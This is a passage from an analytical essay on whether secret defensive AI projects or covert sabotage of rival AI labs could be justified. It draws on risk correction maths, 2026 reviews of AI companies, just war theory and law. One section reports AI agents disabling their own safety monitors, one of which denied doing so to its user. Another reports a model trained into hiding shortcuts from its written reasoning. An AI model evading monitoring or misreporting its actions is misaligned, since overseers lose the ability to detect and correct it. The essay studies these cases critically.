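A group also judges worse when critics can't reach the people who decide. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching in the cold because they feared the seals would fail. After NASA managers challenged them, the company's executives told their chief engineer to put on his "management hat", then withdrew the advice. The engineers were right about the seals, but the commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the original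 recommendation.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give the general form of the correction applied earlier to the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Let *r* be the stated risk, *w* the chance that the analysis is flawed, and *s* the risk if it is. The total risk is

(1 − *w*) × *r* + *w* × *s*

Suppose a group puts the chance that its defensive AI causes a catastrophe at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that its analysis is flawed, in which case the risk is 40%. The total risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. Replacing 1% with 4.9% in the earlier break-even inequality turns a gain of 2 percentage points into a loss of 1.9.

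More work on the same argument hardly helps. If the group refines its analysis until the stated risk is one in a million, the total is still about 4%. Reducing *w* helps much more:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 8.8% |

An independent second analysis can reduce the danger of relying on a flawed safety estimate. If two teams each have a 10% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, both are wrong only 1% of the time. Suppose both estimate the risk at 1%, that this figure is right if either analysis is sound, and that the risk is 40% if both are wrong. The total risk is then 1.4%. But if half the flaws that mislead the first team also mislead the second, both are wrong 5% of the time and the total risk is 3%. A second team therefore helps much less than it appears to if the two teams are friends and use the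 same tests.

Ord and his co-authors distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation. A safety analysis of an AI system can go wrong in all three ways. The developers may wrongly believe that good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour afterwards, their tests may not resemble the real task, or a fault may have switched off a filter that the analysis assumes is running.

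*s* is the hardest number to choose, and 40% is only an illustration. If the analysis is flawed, the group has lost its reason for thinking the system safe, but the system may still be safe. In case A, where maintainers check every software repair, *s* would be tiny. In case B, *s* should be close to the estimate the group would give for an equally powerful system built by strangers, which it probably considers a dangerous project.

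### How well AI companies judged themselves in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In a report published in August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the unpublished version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

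In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR also calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

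Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. The private version shows that its staff had seen the other possibility, so the public wording is weak evidence of self-deception. It is better evidence that a company will choose the more reassuring description when a number is close to a threshold.

Months earlier, METR, an outside evaluator, had noticed a related problem in Anthropic's February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objects that the report's argument overlooks how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. It also warns that staff surveys are hard to calibrate. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice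 as fast as before. These figures measure different things, but a company that relied on the polls would be badly misled.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Zinner found a larger concession in the documents Anthropic prepared for investors. On 26 October the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

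Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

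In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, had disabled monitoring tools that a developer uses to judge its own safety. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases. One agent was told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a program's monitor while moving the program to a new system, then told the user that it hadn't.

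OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour, and that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence. So nobody has shown that the agents were trying to escape oversight. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) mentions several more cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off. A developer who sees no alerts may conclude that nothing is wrong, even though the monitoring is off. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

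A safety measurement can also mislead the people who rely on it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the reasoning a model wrote as it worked. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop would look like success to anyone who read only the reasoning.

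Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident shows how developers could unintentionally train a model to look honest and then believe that it is, though it doesn't show that Google's released models hide their behaviour.

The fourth case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team had the whole picture any longer. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now hold some of these responsibilities. Outsiders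 cannot yet tell whether this weakens the safety work by removing a group that worked only on assessing risks, or strengthens it by placing the people who assess risks alongside the engineers.

All of this is public because OpenAI and Google described their own failures, Anthropic gave METR access, and someone told a newspaper about the Preparedness team. Companies that look hardest for mistakes and admit them will therefore seem worse than companies that do neither. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic revealed, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. He still has to presume that it isn't omitting the worst. A secret project could make all of these mistakes without outsiders finding out.

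### In defence of the developers

Developers know things about their systems that nobody else does. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with its researchers, without trying the unreleased models itself. OpenAI turned observed failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. An outsider who had never seen the failures could not have written those tests. At NASA, too, the engineers with the realistic estimate were insiders. Unlike management, they worked with the hardware every day and had less need for a reassuring number.

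People without a product to defend also get things wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both underestimated the acceleration that Anthropic's data later showed, and neither had an obvious motive to do so. Mistakes that look like corporate self-deception may simply result from a field moving faster than anyone can measure.

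Critics also have motives, since alarming stories attract readers. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. Evaluators, on the other hand, may be too gentle. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team discussed a job at Anthropic during this period and declined an offer.

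Fear of self-deception can become an excuse for doing nothing. People who do nothing keep their jobs, stay out of court and avoid blame, so they have reasons to find the case for acting weak. If they say that nobody can trust their own judgement in such matters, they sound humble while serving their own interests. A group that found a serious software flaw and withheld the fix because it doubted its own motives would leave everyone exposed.

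To correct for this bias, a group should be equally suspicious of its estimates of the risk of going ahead and the risk of waiting. If it adds a margin for error to the first, it should also ask whether it has underestimated the second. The two estimates won't always be equally reliable. People who build a system usually know much more about their own hopes for it than about a rival's laboratory, so they can misjudge the rival in more ways, though they have more motive to misjudge themselves.

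### Checks to adopt beforehand

A group does best to write its conditions for stopping before it knows which answer it will want. OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that when its models reached this level, the company changed its safety controls and kept training of its most advanced models paused while it set alignment benchmarks. Because the pause was expensive, it is better evidence of the company's commitment than the written policy alone.

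Whether a threshold like Anthropic's has been reached can depend on its wording. METR's main benchmark analysis puts the company's speed-up at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That would trigger a rule that applies when the range includes 2, but not one that requires the central estimate to reach 2. The group has to choose between these rules in advance, because once it sees the estimate it will be tempted to choose the one that lets it continue.

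The developer must also write down what it will do once the condition is met. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and do more ambitious security research and alignment tests. These precautions are useful, but none of them stops development. Anthropic's policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following on its own.

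Scoring forecasts makes overconfidence visible. A common method, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a team is 95% sure that its monitor will catch each of ten planted attacks, and the monitor catches eight. The team scores 0.18, but would have scored 0.16 if it had said 80%. The difference between the two scores grows with each additional attack the monitor misses.

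Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so developers have to make smaller forecasts that testing could prove wrong, such as how many serious faults a new tester will find in a month. If they keep predicting two and the testers keep finding nine, they should trust their estimate of extinction risk much less.

The testers should include people whose job is to prove the project wrong. Asking a colleague to play devil's advocate is easy but may not be enough. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people produced better solutions after facing someone who really disagreed with them than after facing someone playing devil's advocate. So the project should hire a few people who think it is a mistake, pay them whether or not it continues, and reward them for the problems they find. For example, they could try to switch off the monitors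 and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

Everybody else can do some of this for themselves. In a later version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (*Creating Convergence*, 1997) told students about the bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. The gap between the two sides' predictions shrank from about $21,800 to $4,700. Listing the weaknesses was probably what helped, because it forced students to look for them, while people readily assume that warnings about bias are meant for others.

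Outside reviewers can examine confidential work if the project clears them to see it. Anthropic published its 2025 risk assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Even rival developers can give the same outsiders access, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did in early 2026 when they took part in the trial assessment that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

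The value of such a review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, although it removed nothing. For its later work on acceleration, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A secret project could give its reviewers the same right without exposing its methods. Readers would still have to take the reviewers' word for the rest, which is a reason to appoint a second team that doesn't share the first team's assumptions, social ties or career hopes.

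## Under what conditions could such a project be justified?

Good reviewers can tell a group whether its estimate of the risk is sound, but not whether it has the right to act on that estimate by damaging other people's property or endangering their lives. Philosophers have worked out conditions for such a right mainly by thinking about self-defence and war, where people also have to decide, without being sure of the facts, whether to do harm to prevent greater harm.

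### Defending other people

Most people accept that a bystander may use force to stop an attacker from killing someone, as long as the force is necessary and proportionate to the threat. The attacker loses some of his own protection against harm by threatening an innocent person. Philosophers say he is liable to the harm, meaning that it doesn't wrong him.

The developers of a dangerous project could be liable in this sense if they are knowingly risking everyone's lives. Many philosophers think that being responsible for an unjust threat is enough, even without any intent to harm. This is the best moral argument for case C, in which a private group secretly builds a tool to disable a rival's hardware. If the rival really is about to cause a catastrophe, it has little ground to object to losing some chips.

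The argument is weaker if the threat turns out not to exist. Suppose a police officer shoots a prankster who is pretending to be a suicide bomber. The officer had good reason to shoot, but the shooting still seems wrong. The officer has an excuse, which removes blame for a wrong act, but not a justification, which would make the act right. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors resembles the prankster in some ways. A group that wrecks the company's data centre and then learns that the system was harmless has at best an excuse, and only if it had good evidence of a threat.

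The company's customers are not liable at all. The same data centre may hold a hospital's records, and the patients have not threatened anyone. In case B, where a group secretly trains a powerful defensive AI, everyone else in the world is in the same position as those patients.

The evidence must also be about the particular project. A 2023 forum post, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, argues that most people could reasonably regard building AGI as a hostile act. One commenter objected that people could say the same about industrialisation, and that treating a rival's technical progress as the start of an attack gives everyone an excuse to strike first. The commenter thought AI might still be a special case, but only because of specific dangers, such as automated armies that could carry out a coup.

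### Conditions from just war theory

Just war theory is a long tradition of thought about when a country may go to war. Under it, a war must have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, it must be a last resort, its harm must be proportionate, and a legitimate authority must make the decision.

An act can be proportionate when compared with doing nothing, but to judge whether it is a last resort, one must compare it with every other option. In the earlier example, acting alone gained 2 percentage points and persuasion gained 3, so acting alone was proportionate but not a last resort.

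People don't have to try every alternative before acting covertly, because something else nearly always has some chance of working. If a less harmful option is just as likely to succeed, they must take it. If it is less likely to succeed, they have to weigh the harm it avoids against the lower chance of success. Suppose a covert attack has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous project and giving the evidence to regulators has a 40% chance. Most people would choose the regulators, but the choice would be much harder if going to them had only a 2% chance of working.

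The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* points out that when the only alternative to war is submission, last resort becomes the same test as proportionality. A group that considers only sabotage and doing nothing has therefore dropped one of the tests, perhaps without noticing. In December 2026 it has other options, including taking its evidence to officials who have already delayed several models.

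A proportionality estimate for case C has to include the risk of war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. They warn that after a secret cyberattack, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues discuss attacks by states, but a private attack could cause the same mistake, and the saboteurs might not know about the crisis they were making worse.

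Some philosophers think that a prospect of success isn't a separate requirement from proportionality, since pointless harm is always disproportionate. A small chance of success can be enough if the stakes are high. But a failed attack can still do harm, because a rival who discovers it may be as angry as one who suffers a successful attack. In the earlier example, a countermeasure lowered the risk by 5 points but added 1 point of its own and 2 by provoking others. If its chance of working falls from 50% to 25%, the benefit falls to 2.5 points while the added risks stay at 3, so a net gain of 2 points becomes a net loss of half a point.

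Traditionally, only rulers and states had legitimate authority to start a war. Whoever starts a war acts in a community's name and exposes its members to retaliation, so the community should have some say. Critics reply that the right to defend lives doesn't come from governments, and that other groups can also act with people's authorisation. A secret private group has no authorisation, because the people it wants to protect don't know it exists. If China mistook a private attack for an American one, for example, Americans whom nobody had consulted would suffer the response. On one view, the lack of authorisation doesn't rule out acting, but is a further wrong that the benefits have to outweigh.

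### Supreme emergency and dirty hands

In 1973 the American political theorist Michael Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre to describe situations in which a political leader can do the right thing only by doing something wrong. One of his examples was a leader who has a suspected terrorist tortured in the hope of saving hundreds of people. Another was a decent politician who wins an important election by promising building contracts to a corrupt local boss. Walzer thought such leaders were right to act but still guilty, and should face some penalty.

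Michael Walzer later narrowed the exception a great deal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain faced a "supreme emergency" early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely, and that this justified bombing German cities even though the bombing deliberately killed thousands of civilians. Once the danger had passed, he argued, the same bombing was simply immoral. By 2004 he held that only the threatened death of a whole community could justify dirty hands.

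Even an emergency of this size can end before people notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands* observes that a German invasion of Britain was no longer likely after the Battle of Britain in 1940, so the exception may cover very little of the bombing. A group that builds a disabling tool in an emergency would also have to keep checking whether the emergency had ended.

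Human extinction is serious enough. Walzer called the loss of a community's way of life greater than any other imaginable loss "except for the destruction of humanity itself". But his exception is for political and military leaders. He thought that individuals may attack only their attackers, even to save their own lives, and that communities seem to have wider rights, though he wasn't sure he could explain the difference.

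The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands challenges Walzer on this point, since a mother struggling to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may face a necessity just as strong as a government's. Walzer was also much more suspicious of terrorists who said they had no alternative than of governments that said so. He later conceded that terrorism might be justified against genocide, then suggested in another paper that it might only be excusable.

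A private group could argue that this double standard is unfair, but one can also remove it by becoming more suspicious of governments rather than less suspicious of private groups. Walzer's doubts about people who say they have run out of options seem reasonable whoever those people are.

The entry adds the useful condition that people who plead necessity must also try to change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary. A new leader who inherits an unjust war may have to continue it briefly in order to withdraw safely, but should meanwhile change the policies that led to the war. The group in case C would similarly have to try to make its tool unnecessary, for example by helping to develop verification tools.

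Some philosophers reject the idea of dirty hands. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think choosing the lesser evil is simply right, so a leader who chooses it may feel guilty but has done nothing wrong. Absolutists think some acts, such as deliberately killing innocent people, are wrong whatever the results. Threshold deontologists think people must respect rights unless doing so would be catastrophic. They disagree about where the threshold is, but an AI catastrophe is one of the few events that would cross almost any threshold if it were certain.

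### Risking lives without consent

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* imagines its nearsighted writer being drugged in an alley and given laser eye surgery. Even if the operation went perfectly, the surgeon would have wronged him by taking the choice away. The post directs this objection at AI companies that risk everyone's lives and promise everyone the benefits. The objection applies equally to the group in case B.

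The objection has to allow people to put others at risk without asking in some cases, because otherwise nobody could drive a car. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that a person may be exposed to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly fits, since most people benefit from roads, the rules are public and insurers compensate victims. A defensive AI that worked would also benefit everyone, but a secret project has no public rules, and nobody could be compensated if humanity went extinct.

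The group's best justification for its secret project is that it makes each person safer. If a dangerous project exposes everyone to a 20% chance of death and the group lowers the total risk to 18%, everyone has a reason to agree. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient, who can't be asked for consent. But the group has chosen not to ask anyone, and many people would dispute its risk estimates.

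This disagreement can be added to the earlier inequality, in which *d* is the reduction in risk, *q* the project's own risk and *a* the risk from provoking others. A consequentialist would act if *d* is greater than *q* + *a*. Someone who thinks that causing a catastrophe is *k* times as bad as failing to prevent one would act only if

*d* > *kq* + *a*

Here *a* has no extra weight, because the people who respond to the provocation share the responsibility. If *d* is 5, *q* is 1 and *a* is 2, the project breaks even when *k* is 3. Anyone who gives more weight than that to harm they themselves cause should reject the project, although a consequentialist would accept it.

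One commenter on the post allowed an exception for conquering the world by force if the only alternative really is extinction by a hostile AI. But the commenter doubted that a group with a safe AI could claim this exception, because building one shows that others can build safe AIs too. On this view, the better the group in case B proves that its system is safe, the less reason it has to impose the system on everybody.

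### Must people who break the law do so openly?

Political philosophers have asked a similar question about protest. The most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience comes from John Rawls, who described it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, Rawls also expected protesters to warn the authorities in advance and accept their punishment. He saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Accepting punishment shows that the protesters still respect the legal system as a whole.

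Critics point out that the police can prevent a protest they know about, so many of them allow protesters to act in secret if they take responsibility afterwards. Edward Snowden secretly collected documents about American surveillance, then gave his name and defended what he had done. Rawls himself accepted some hidden law-breaking, such as helping people escape from slavery, but didn't call it civil disobedience.

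A countermeasure is meant primarily to delay a dangerous project, not to appeal to anyone. In this it resembles tree-spiking, in which environmental activists put metal spikes into trees, mainly to keep loggers from cutting them down. *Disruptive Disobedience* (Edyvane and Kulenovic, 2017) argues that secret and anonymous law-breaking of this kind can be justified in a democracy, but it must target a practice that excludes citizens from things they need to take part as equals, such as education, public spaces or a real hearing. Since the aim is to end the practice and not to persuade people, secrecy is acceptable if it makes the disruption more effective.

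Edyvane and Kulenovic don't accept fear of prison as a sufficient reason for secrecy. One of their examples is Aaron Swartz, an activist who used a laptop hidden in a closet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to download 4.8 million academic articles. He faced up to 35 years in prison. But they note that people who share his aims can organise boycotts and demonstrations at little or no legal risk.

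AI engineers have even better alternatives. More than 1,200 of them, for example, have publicly called for tools to slow AI down. People in countries without an AI industry have a stronger complaint, because they have almost no say in what American and Chinese companies do. A group could claim to act for them, but it would first have to find out whether they wanted it to.

### Is data poisoning civil disobedience?

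In an April 2026 article republished by Stuff, three researchers at Monash University argued that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience. They compared it with earlier sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls. Quoting Rawls, they argued that poisoning could be consistent with the principles of justice behind democratic institutions if AI companies have the state's approval to violate people's privacy, copyright or right to secure work.

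Poison Fountain, which feeds corrupted text to AI companies' web crawlers, doesn't fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience well. The campaign is public, but its organisers are anonymous and haven't offered to accept punishment. Civil disobedience also has to break a law, and someone who puts nonsense on their own website may not be breaking one, though Stuff notes that American or British computer-misuse laws might apply. If the poisoning is legal, it is ordinary protest, however much damage it does.

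Edyvane and Kulenovic's theory fits some cases of data poisoning better. They draw on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who called voting and earning the two great emblems of public standing in America. Artists who lose their income to AI systems trained on their pictures could say they are losing some of that standing. If they alter their own pictures so that an AI system learns nothing useful from them, they also interfere with very little that belongs to anyone else.

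Someone who wants to damage every AI system to prevent extinction needs a different argument, closer to an appeal to supreme emergency. That argument requires a better prospect of success than data poisoning has shown so far, and a benefit that outweighs the harm to ordinary users.

### Secret methods and an informed overseer

A project can keep its methods secret and still be accountable. Judges approve wiretaps in secret, but under laws that everyone can read. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has argued that a democracy can keep secrets if its citizens can openly debate which kinds of secret to allow. For a defensive AI, the public would need to know that such projects may exist, who can stop them and when the secrecy must end, but not how the system recognises an attack. Bengio's proposal for confidential labs under an international body roughly meets this standard.

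The overseer needs the power to see everything, to stop the project, and to tell the public if the developers ignore its orders. It shouldn't depend on the developers for money. Confidentiality and public reporting can coexist. International nuclear inspectors must protect the industrial secrets they learn, but their agency still publishes regular, detailed reports.

In case C, if an official with the right powers approved the tool, the group would no longer be acting privately. If only a private board knew, its members would have no more right to authorise sabotage than the engineers, and prosecutors might treat them as accomplices.

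### Article XII

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, show how states could supply the missing authority. Their draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

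Article XII of the treaty lets a member state take "Protective Actions" to stop someone from building superintelligence, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, in extreme cases, military strikes. The state may do so only if it has credible evidence that a country or group is working on superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

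The state also has to publish a statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits, that explains the action's purpose, identifies its targets, and promises to stop once stated conditions are met. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions against a state that acted improperly.

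This covers nearly all the conditions from just war theory, and it allows secret preparation while requiring a public explanation. But the review happens only after the damage is done. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most likely to act, and Article XII doesn't bar either of them from reviewing its own action. Countries that never joined could also become targets. The draft justifies this by the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, which training an AI system is not. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

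The draft treaty would give private groups no right to sabotage anyone. Their role would be to report what they know, and the draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and protection from retaliation. If the group in case B secretly trained a system above the limit, it would be breaking the treaty's central rule, and a member state could send saboteurs to stop it.

### The legal position

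In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally without authorisation, with up to ten years in prison for a typical first offence. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence and allows a life sentence if the act causes or risks serious harm to human welfare or national security. The British law also makes it a crime to make a tool intending that someone use it for such an offence, so the group in case C could be guilty before it attacked anything. The American law exempts authorised activity by intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but not by private groups.

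The group's lawyers would probably plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Courts usually require that the harm was imminent, that the act could be expected to prevent it and that no reasonable legal alternative existed. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), a case about escaped prisoners, the Supreme Court held that the defence fails if the defendant had such an alternative. In 2001 it questioned whether federal courts can recognise the defence at all unless Congress has provided for it. A defendant who feared an unfinished system would struggle to prove that the harm was imminent, and prosecutors would ask why the group hadn't gone to the authorities.

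Security researchers in case A face less legal risk if they test their own copies of the software. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. In case B, a group that trains a system on its own computers isn't breaking into anything, though rules that require large developers to disclose information might apply. Computer-crime law therefore does little to restrict case B, even though that project could put the most people at risk.

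### Verdicts on the three cases

| Condition | Case A: repairing software flaws | Case B: secret defensive AI | Case C: covert disabling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against an unjust threat | Met | Plausible | Met only if the target really is dangerous |
| Last resort | Easily met, since the repairs harm almost nobody | Doubtful, since supervised labs could do the work | Doubtful while officials can still act |
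| Proportionality | Met if the list of flaws stays safe | Depends on a risk that developers tend to underestimate | Depends on how the rival and its government respond |
| Prospect of success | Good where maintainers install the repairs | Unknown | Probably a short delay |
| Legitimate authority | Maintainers accept or reject each repair | None | None |
| Consent to the risk | Mostly met | Not met | Not met |
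| Answerability | Met once the group publishes the flaws | Possible with a strong overseer | Not met |
| **Most likely to fail** | **Answerability, if secrecy lasts too long** | **Proportionality** | **Legitimate authority** |

Consequentialists and defenders of rights would both approve of case A, but they might disagree about how the group should find the flaws. A consequentialist could allow the group to search a hospital's network without permission if this made patients safer, while a defender of rights would expect it to ask the hospital first.

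Consequentialists and defenders of rights could disagree more sharply about case B. A consequentialist would accept the project if its expected benefits exceeded its risks after a generous correction for the developers' bias. Without outside checks, nobody can make that correction with much confidence, so in practice a consequentialist should usually reject the project. A defender of rights would object even if the benefits were large enough, because the group is risking the lives of people who threatened nobody and had no chance to refuse. Public authorisation and a strong overseer would answer much of this objection, but the project would then no longer be private or fully secret.

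In case C, rights partly support acting, since reckless developers may have lost their claim to the hardware. A defender of rights might therefore find a narrow attack on that hardware easier to accept than case B. The obstacles are that customers depend on the data centre, people might suffer from retaliation, and the attackers lack authority. A consequentialist judging only this attack might approve of it if the gain was large enough. One choosing the general rule with the best results would probably forbid it, because the unilateralist's curse means that allowing every convinced group to attack would lead to too many attacks.

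Building the tool without using it does less harm, though theft and the temptation to use it remain risks. Both kinds of philosopher could more easily accept the tool if a government had authorised it and an independent body controlled it.

### If extinction is near and no authority will act

Someone who believes this has a powerful reply. The requirement for authority exists to protect people, so it makes little sense to respect it if everyone will die as a result. People who are about to be killed may defend themselves without official permission. Walzer allowed governments to kill innocent civilians to save one community, so it would be strange to forbid a private group to destroy some computers to save every community.

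The reply also holds up if we give much more weight to harm that the group causes itself. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90%, so that the countermeasure lowers it by 22.5 points, as in the earlier example. If the project's own risk is 1 point and the risk from provoking others is 2, acting is still better when *k* is 10, because 22.5 is greater than 10 × 1 + 2 = 12. This helps case C more than case B. If the group's own AI adds 30 points of risk, as in the earlier example, case B fails even when *k* is 1.

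For such a project to be justified, the group behind it has to be right that catastrophe is near, that it has found the right target, that no authority will act in time and that its tool will work. If it is 80% sure of each and the four are independent, it should be only about 41% sure of them all. Developers of dangerous systems can also reason in much the same way as the group. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. A principle that lets people take enormous risks because they are convinced that others will do worse would also justify the race that the group wants to stop.

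If all four beliefs were true, and the tool damaged only the dangerous project's hardware, it would be hard to condemn the group for using it. Even so, the emergency would excuse only the secrecy the operation needed. The group could give its evidence to officials beforehand without revealing the tool, and stop as soon as any of them took over the response. Afterwards it could identify itself, explain what it had done and let a court judge whether the emergency had been real.
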